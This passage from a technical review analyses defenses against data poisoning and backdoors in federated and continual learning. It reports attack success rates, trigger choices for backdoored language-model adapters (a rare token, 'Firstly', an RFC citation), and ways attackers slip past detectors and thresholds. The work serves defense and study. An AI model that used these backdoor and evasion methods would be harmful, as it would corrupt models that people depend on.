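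FLTrust depends on how well the trusted data represents the task. Cao and colleagues skewed the trusted dataset toward one class and measured the model's error on CIFAR-10 without any attack. The error was 18% when 40% of the trusted examples came from that class and 21% when 60% did. When 80% did, the error rose to 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

### Attackers who know the rule

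Cao and colleagues also tested attacks tuned to each rule, with 20% of the participants malicious and their data unevenly distributed. These are the error rates in per cent:

| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, tuned attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 4 | not tested | 16 | not tested |
| Krum | 10 | 91 | 54 | 90 |
| FLTrust | 5 | 6 | 18 | 20 |

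An attacker who knew that the server used Krum could make the model useless. Krum also worsened the model's performance when there was no attack, partly because it uses only one participant's update per round.

FLTrust resisted attack much better, but its own designers devised the attack on it and acknowledge that stronger ones may exist. Its resistance also depended on representative trusted data. When 60% of the trusted examples came from one class, the tuned attack raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 21% to 68%. These attackers knew every participant's data and updates, far more than the attacker in single-task poisoning does. Fung and colleagues point out that making malicious updates differ more from one another to evade FoolsGold also makes them serve the attacker's goal less directly.

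### Poison in honest participants' data

The tests so far date from 2020 or earlier, used image classifiers and other small models, and assumed that poison comes from malicious participants. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies language models and honest participants who unknowingly train on contaminated public data. In its experiments, ten participants fine-tuned LoRA adapters for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer trivia questions. The trigger was either a rare token or the ordinary word "Firstly".

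With 10% of the training data poisoned and scattered among the participants, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%. Even with 2% poisoned, it was more than 70%. When the poison was confined to some participants, with 10% of each one's data poisoned, the success rate rose from below 1% with one in ten participants affected to above 60% with four in ten.

Zhao and colleagues call existing defenses "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but their results are more favorable. They tested Krum, FreqFed (which analyzes updates by frequency) and FoundationFL (which adds synthetic updates before combining them). When fewer than half of the participants were affected, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero and reduced ordinary accuracy by 1% to 2%. All three methods failed when most participants were affected. Lelle cites the finding in the adapter study but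 leaves out this condition.

These rules fail because they work by comparing updates. If every participant's data contains the same share of poison, every update contains a similar trace of it, and the comparison reveals nothing. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that defenses fail when poison reaches all participants, but it shares its two lead authors with the earlier paper, so it is not independent confirmation. It proposes looking for poisoned examples by their gradients and clustering the results across participants, which checks individual examples rather than whole updates.

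Zhao, Hu and Liu also measured how strongly the backdoor shows in the combined update. They took the average update of the affected participants, subtracted that of the clean ones, and used the result as the backdoor direction. Their backdoor signal-to-noise ratio is

‖part of the combined update along that direction‖² / ‖remainder‖²

The direction resembles a backdoor vector averaged over many participants, and it has the same limitation that one must already know which participants are affected. The ratio rose quickly in early rounds, peaked and then declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the triggered examples cause almost no error, so the affected participants' updates look like clean ones. The same should happen in a task sequence. If one poisoned task goes undetected, a second task with the same trigger may leave little trace, because the model already gives the response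 the attacker wants.

### Small failures over many rounds

A screen that removes most malicious updates in each round may still fail over many rounds, because the updates it misses accumulate. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) calls this backdoor leakage. If three malicious participants take part in each round and the screen catches 95% of their updates, about 150 malicious updates will reach the model in 1,000 rounds.

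In an experiment on handwritten characters with 3% of the participants malicious, the attack success rate approached 100% under every existing defense they tested, over 12,000 rounds. With more malicious participants, it took far fewer. The table gives attack success rates in per cent under continuous training, which lasted 1,200 rounds for the characters:

| Defense | Characters, 15% malicious | Characters, 45% malicious | CIFAR-10, 15% malicious | CIFAR-10, 45% malicious |
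|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| FoolsGold | 99.7 | 100 | 89.7 | 91.4 |
| Activation filter | 99.0 | 100 | 75.8 | 90.9 |
| Shadow learning | 0.7 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 18.7 |

The FoolsGold result is far worse than the one Fung and colleagues reported. But the experiments are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used a backdoor rather than wrong labels alone and let the attacker corrupt different participants in each round.

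Shadow learning trains two models, a backbone and a shadow model. The backbone learns from every update, including malicious ones, and so acquires the backdoor. The shadow model starts from random weights, learns only from participants who pass a filter, and stops training early. At test time, the method uses the backbone's prediction unless it is the attacker's target class, in which case it uses the shadow model's prediction. If the defender does not know the target class, the method can train a shadow model for each candidate class.

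Stopping early helps only if the model learns the task before it learns the backdoor. With 3% of the participants malicious, accuracy on the characters reached 99% while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. With 25% malicious, the model learned the backdoor first. The filter is meant to reduce the malicious share enough for early stopping to work. It checks for outliers among the participants' average activations for the suspected class, instead of comparing their weights.

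Differences between honest participants again made the filter less effective. With 15% malicious participants and one average over all of each participant's data, the attack success rate was 2.2% when participants had similar data, but 57.2% when each had the characters of particular writers, as in the original dataset. Separate averages for the suspected class reduced the higher rate to 3.1%, but they require participants to reveal more about their data.

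This work is the closest link between federated screening and task sequences, but Wang and colleagues distinguish their setting from continual learning. Their model must do well on the current data, which may drift, and need not remember earlier data. Their attacker is also present in every round and keeps renewing the backdoor. If only one task is poisoned, later clean tasks would usually weaken an ordinary backdoor, as Guo and colleagues found. Leakage is therefore a danger mainly when poisoned tasks keep arriving, for instance from a regular supplier.

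Shadow learning would be hard to use in class-incremental learning. A shadow model trained from scratch on the newest task would not have learned the old classes, so it could not correct the label of a triggered image from one of them. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they made four classes scarce partway through training. The shadow model did poorly by itself, and the method needed the backbone for those classes.

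### What a task sequence lacks

A trainer who receives one task at a time has no simultaneous updates to compare, so it can only compare an update with earlier tasks or a trusted reference. Of the two detectors for task sequences, one uses an early task assumed to be clean and the other uses the previous task. Earlier updates are poorer comparisons than other updates from the same federated round, because they started from different weights.

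Applying Krum to earlier tasks would favor tasks that repeat old material. In class-incremental learning every task is unusual, much like the participants who each held a single digit, and Multi-Krum removed honest participants in that case. FoolsGold instead penalizes similar updates, so it might detect several poisoned tasks that all push the model in the same direction. However, it would miss a single poisoned task that resembles no other, and it would treat two clean tasks on similar subjects as suspicious.

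A federated server can also tolerate a slightly poisoned update because it averages that update with many clean ones. When a model learns tasks in sequence, it takes on the whole update from each accepted task, so a screen that is good enough for a federated server may be too lenient.

FLTrust's approach transfers best to continual learning. Before accepting a task, the trainer could train a second copy of the current model on a few trusted examples of that task and compare the two updates, which would share a starting point. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, a model trained only on the 100 trusted digits had an error of 21%, while a model trained on other people's updates, with the same digits used to judge them, had an error of 5%. A few trusted examples can therefore be enough to check an update's direction even when they are too few to train a good model.

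The trusted examples would have to come from the new task, since those from old tasks would resemble the skewed datasets that made FLTrust fail. The cutoff at a right angle would also be too loose, because poison may turn an update by only a few degrees. FLTrust was tested with one training step per round, while the update for a whole task sums thousands of steps and contains far more random variation.

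A trainer with several suppliers could order the same task from each, train a separate copy of the current model on each version, and compare the updates. Using the same seed and settings for every copy would remove some of the variation that honest participants show in federated learning. The method multiplies the cost of data and training, and it fails if most of the suppliers collected their data from the same contaminated source.

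## From a score to a decision about a task

A trainer sets a threshold on the detector's score, keeps the tasks that score below it, and acts on those that score above it. A lower threshold catches more poisoned tasks but also flags more clean ones. How much the trainer should trust a flag also depends on how common poisoned tasks are, which the detector cannot measure.

### How many alarms are real

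If π is the share of tasks that are poisoned, R the recall and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The activation-shift detector, with the largest clean angle as its threshold, had a recall of 80% for the uniform attack and apparently one false alarm in 45 clean tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, those rates would give:

| | 8% of tasks poisoned | 1% of tasks poisoned |
|---|---|---|
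| Poisoned tasks, and how many are flagged | 80, of which 64 | 10, of which 8 |
| Clean tasks, and how many are flagged | 920, of which 20 | 990, of which 22 |
| Precision | 76% | 27% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. When poisoning is rare, there are so many clean tasks that even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

With only 45 clean tasks tested, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 12%, which changes the results considerably:

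| False alarm rate | Precision, 8% poisoned | Precision, 1% poisoned | Chance of a false alarm in 50 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 95% | 67% | 18% |
| 2.2% (1 in 45) | 76% | 27% | 67% |
| 12% | 37% | 6% | over 99% |

Uncertainty about recall matters much less. As recall varies across its interval, from 58% to 92%, the precision in the first column changes only from 69% to 78%. A researcher with a limited budget would therefore learn more from testing extra clean tasks than extra attacks. At the same recall, with 1% of tasks poisoned, the researcher would need to test about 370 clean tasks without a false alarm to be 95% confident that at least half of all alarms are real.

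### Repeated testing

The last column of the table assumes that false alarms are independent. They may not be if the trainer sets one threshold at the start and applies it to every later task. Suppose the threshold is far too low in one sequence out of ten, where it flags 22% of clean tasks, and causes no false alarms in the other nine. The average rate is still 2.2%, but only about one sequence in ten has any false alarm in 50 clean tasks, and that sequence has about eleven.

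If false alarms are independent, keeping the chance of any false alarm over 50 clean tasks to 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per task. Reaching that rate requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall. If the scores of clean and poisoned tasks followed bell curves of equal width, recall would fall from 80% to about 41%. The threshold that Hu and Duan calculate rises with the number of tasks because it includes the same kind of correction.

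### What a wrong decision costs

Missing a poisoned task damages the model, but skipping a clean one leaves it ignorant of that task's classes. Pawlak and colleagues give no accuracy for a model that skips a task, but their results allow a rough estimate. Their overall accuracy is an average over tasks. Suppose that the model scores zero on the skipped task and does as well on the others as it did in the clean run. With LwF, the overall accuracies in per cent are then:

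| Dataset | Clean task kept | Uniform attack kept | Bait attack kept | Task skipped (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 46.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.8 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 38.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.3 | 29.7 | 35.1 | 33.5 |

Skipping a poisoned task can be worse than training on it. On CIFAR-10, a model that accepts the uniform attack scores about 7 points higher than one that never sees the task, because it still learns something from blurred pictures. The estimates for skipping are probably a little low, since a model with fewer classes to learn should forget less. They also depend on how accuracy is averaged, because the first CIFAR-100 task has fifty classes but the same weight as a task with ten. If every class counts equally, skipping the poisoned task gives about 35%, compared with 30% under the uniform attack.

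The costs imply a minimum probability of poisoning at which skipping is worthwhile. If skipping a clean task costs C points and skipping a poisoned one gains G points, the trainer should skip a flagged task only if the probability that it is poisoned exceeds

C / (C + G)

For the bait attack on CIFAR-10, C is 10.0 and G is 4.5, so the probability must exceed 69%. A precision of 27% would be far too low. The calculation changes if the trainer can obtain clean data for the same classes, because rejecting a task then only causes a delay.

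### Where thresholds come from

A trusted early task is the simplest source. If that task is itself poisoned, training on it several times gives no protection, because every run learns from the same poisoned data. Results from Pawlak and colleagues show how sensitive recall is to a threshold that is too high. When they added the interquartile range of the clean angles to the largest angle, the reported recall for the bait attack fell from 60% to 20%. (The F1 score printed beside it fits a recall of about 5% better.)

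A rolling average doesn't require a trusted task, but an attacker can push it up gradually. Hu and Duan set the limit at 2.5 times the average of the last five scores. An attacker who controls several tasks in a row, rather than just one, could raise the score by 40% each time without being flagged, and after ten tasks it would be 29 times its original value.

Benign changes in the stream cause the opposite error, in which the detector flags a clean task. After five very similar tasks with scores of 0.2, an ordinary task with a score of 0.5 reaches the limit. Leaving flagged scores out of the average stops a single attack from raising the limit, but if clean scores rise permanently from 1 to 3, the limit stays at 2.5 and the detector rejects every task from then on.

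A defender who has labeled examples of clean and poisoned models can choose a threshold by measuring its errors on them. That threshold may then fail on attacks unlike the examples, as the adapter classifiers did. Lelle found a related weakness in a detector that runs the model instead of reading its weights. The detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of prompt injections and measures how often the adapter classifies them as benign. The score is the highest of the 21 rates minus their average.

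With a threshold that flagged none of the four clean adapters, this detector caught all 30 poisoned ones, even when its list of phrases did not include the exact trigger. The trigger cited an RFC, a type of internet standards document, and citations of other RFCs also activated the backdoor. When Lelle removed every RFC citation from the list, recall fell to 83%. A defender could not have predicted which substitute phrases would work, because a poisoned Llama model learned to react mainly to the word "per" at the start of the same trigger.

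### Clean tasks that look abnormal

A clean task could produce a high score, most obviously if it comes from a new domain, such as X-rays after holiday photographs, but also if it has many labeling errors or is unusually difficult.

The effect of labeling errors depends on how well the model already performs the task. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 95%, and 20% of the new labels are wrong at random. If all the labels were correct, this probability would be 0.05 below its target of 1. The noisy labels lower the average target to 0.8, which puts the probability 0.15 above it. The first training step is therefore about three times as long and undoes some of what the model has learned. If the model starts at chance, the same noise shortens the first step by 40%. A test based on the task vector's length might therefore flag a noisy version of a familiar task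 and miss a noisy version of a new one.

Noise also raises the task-to-task score. The false-alarm guarantee assumes equally noisy labels in every clean task. If both tasks in a comparison normally contribute equally to the score, and the noise in one of them becomes four times as large, the typical score rises to

√((1 + 4²) / 2) ≈ 2.9

times its usual value. That exceeds the factor of 2.5 used in the experiments.

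A harder task may keep the training error high for longer, so that the weights keep moving in later epochs and the update is longer. But a task can also be hard because its examples push the weights in conflicting directions, in which case the model learns little and the update may be shorter.

Neither study of detection in task sequences measured how far such tasks move a model. The nearest measurement is of a smaller change, using a different random seed. In Lelle's 7B adapters, changing the seed moved the weight statistic by up to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, while changing the number of poisoned examples with the same seed moved it by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Clean tasks on different subjects presumably vary more than repeated runs on the same examples, so the false alarm rate in practice is likely to be higher than experiments with similar tasks suggest.

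Before relying on a threshold, a trainer could measure how high clean tasks can score. The trainer would start from the saved weights, train on a few unusual public datasets, such as satellite images or photographs with some labels shuffled, record the scores and discard the trained weights. Each dataset requires one training run. If these clean tasks score as high as deliberate attacks, no threshold on that score can separate the two.

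### Rolling back or holding a task for inspection

Rollback removes a flagged task's update exactly, whatever the attack was, and requires only one extra copy of the model. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how much the tasks overlap. In Hu and Duan's experiments on CIFAR-100, rejecting tasks reduced accuracy only a little, because the remaining slices contained the same classes. In class-incremental learning, the rejected task may be the only source of its classes, so the model could fail to learn them.

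Quarantine begins with the same rollback, but the trainer keeps the data for inspection and can train on the task later if it proves clean. A false alarm then leads to an inspection and a delay instead of the loss of ten classes. With 1% of 1,000 tasks poisoned, an inspector would have to check 30 tasks at the rates in the first table, or about 127 at a false alarm rate of 12%. Neither study tested quarantine. It also requires permission to keep the data for a while, which a continual learner may not have.

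How easily an inspector finds the poison depends on the attack. If 90% of a class is blurred, as harmful single-task poisoning requires, the chance that three randomly chosen images from it are all sharp is 0.1%. A backdoor is much harder to find by sampling. Lelle planted 25 poisoned examples in the training data, and a random sample of 50 from that data would miss all of them about 10% of the time. With 15 poisoned examples, enough for a reliable backdoor in the larger model, the chance rises to about 24%. An inspector who sees a poisoned example might also mistake it for an ordinary labeling error unless several contain the same phrase.

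A second automatic test can reduce the number of inspections. If two tests had the recall and false alarm rate used above and made independent errors, about 93% of the tasks flagged by both would be poisoned, even if only 1% of all tasks were. Recall would fall to 64%. Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent. Lelle's weight statistic and phrase test had a rank correlation of 0.74, although part of that comes from both responding to real backdoors.

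### Subtracting the task later

A trainer may discover the problem only after the model has learned further tasks. Restoring the old weights would then discard those tasks as well, and relearning them requires data that may no longer exist. The trainer could instead subtract the flagged task's sequential update, but this is exact only immediately after the task, when θₜ − τₜ = θₜ₋₁ and the subtraction is equivalent to a rollback.

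Subtracting a poisoned task's update after later tasks have been trained can move the model farther from its clean state. In the one-weight model used to explain the task-to-task detector, the poisoned task moves the weight from its clean value of 1 to 5, and two clean tasks then bring it back to 3 and then to 2. Subtracting the poisoned update of 4 gives −2, which is 3 away from the clean value, while the weight was only 1 away before the subtraction. This happens because the later tasks had already undone three quarters of the damage, and subtracting the full update removes that part again.

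The trainer should subtract only what remains of the update. In this model each later task halves it, so 1 of the original 4 is left, and 2 − 1 gives the correct weight. For many weights, the update rule studied by Hu and Duan implies that one further task changes the remainder r to

(Q + H)⁻¹ H r

where Q is the curvature of that task's loss and H is its penalty matrix. A trainer could keep a copy of each suspicious update and apply this formula after every task. The result is exact only if the losses are quadratic and the later penalties would have been the same without the poisoned task. In a deep network, later tasks may also build on features that the flagged task introduced, and then no simple fraction of its update is the right amount.

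Subtracting the task's vector would also remove whatever the model legitimately learned from the task. Subtracting a backdoor vector avoids this but requires a clean twin of the model. Subtracting a known trigger's vector does not require a twin, but it only partly reduced plain attacks in the 2025 experiments on merged models. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues also tested it on attacks that average several backdoor vectors. On ImageNet100 without a defense, averaging barely changed the attack success rate, raising it from 84.0% to 84.8%. Subtracting the BadNets vector lowered the plain attack's success rate to 65.3%, but the averaged attack's only to 80.9%. Averaging may therefore make an attack more resistant to subtraction without making it noticeably stronger.

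For a late correction, estimating the trigger's direction from the current model, as *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* does, might work better than using an old update, because the estimate would reflect the later tasks. However, the trainer would need the trigger.

### Strength against detectability

A weak attack is harder to detect, but it may do too little damage to need detecting. In the image-corruption experiments, the mildest corruptions did almost no harm, though Pawlak and colleagues did not measure whether they were also harder to detect.

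Attacks of similar strength can differ in how easily they are detected. On CIFAR-100, the uniform and bait attacks did about equal harm overall, but the detector missed 20% of the uniform attacks and 40% of the bait attacks. Counting only missed attacks, the expected damage is 0.2 × 9.7 = 1.9 points for the uniform attack and 0.4 × 8.9 = 3.6 points for the bait attack. By this measure, an attack of moderate strength can be the most dangerous. One that did half the damage of the uniform attack but escaped detection 80% of the time would do 3.9 points of damage on average.

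Hu and Duan's convergence theorem gives a version of this trade-off for linear regression. Halving the permitted chance of any false alarm doubles the upper bound on the error that undetected attacks can cause. But the theorem concerns the overall error in the weights, not the model's response to a trigger.

The adapter experiments suggest that the trade-off largely fails for backdoors if the detector looks only at weights. For the 7B model, Lelle reports these averages, with the weight statistic in units of 0.00001:

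| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean prompts | Weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 98.1% | 6.13 |
| 5 | 26% | 97.7% | 6.13 |
| 7 | 66% | 97.7% | 6.13 |
| 10 | 85% | 96.8% | 6.24 |
| 15 | 96% | 97.4% | 6.13 |

The attack went from ineffective to nearly always successful while the statistic barely changed. The 1.5B model sometimes showed the opposite mismatch, where an adapter trained with five poisoned examples had no working backdoor but a higher weight statistic than every clean adapter. Each average covers only three or four adapters, but neither model shows the steady relation between damage and detectability that a defender would want.

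Lelle's phrase test follows the strength of the backdoor more closely, because it measures the model's behavior. In the 1.5B model, the score was 0.02 with five poisoned examples, the same as for a clean adapter, but rose to 0.22 with fifteen and 0.72 with twenty-five. The test works only if some of its phrases resemble the trigger. With a different trigger, an invented administrator's authorization, the backdoor responded to no other category of phrase on the list, and the test failed entirely when the list contained nothing similar.

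The trainer can also limit how strong a backdoor becomes by using a smaller adapter, which doesn't depend on detecting the poisoned task. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack on the 1.5B model succeeded 53% of the time on average at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed between 95% and 97%, so for a task this simple, the smaller adapter weakened the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy.
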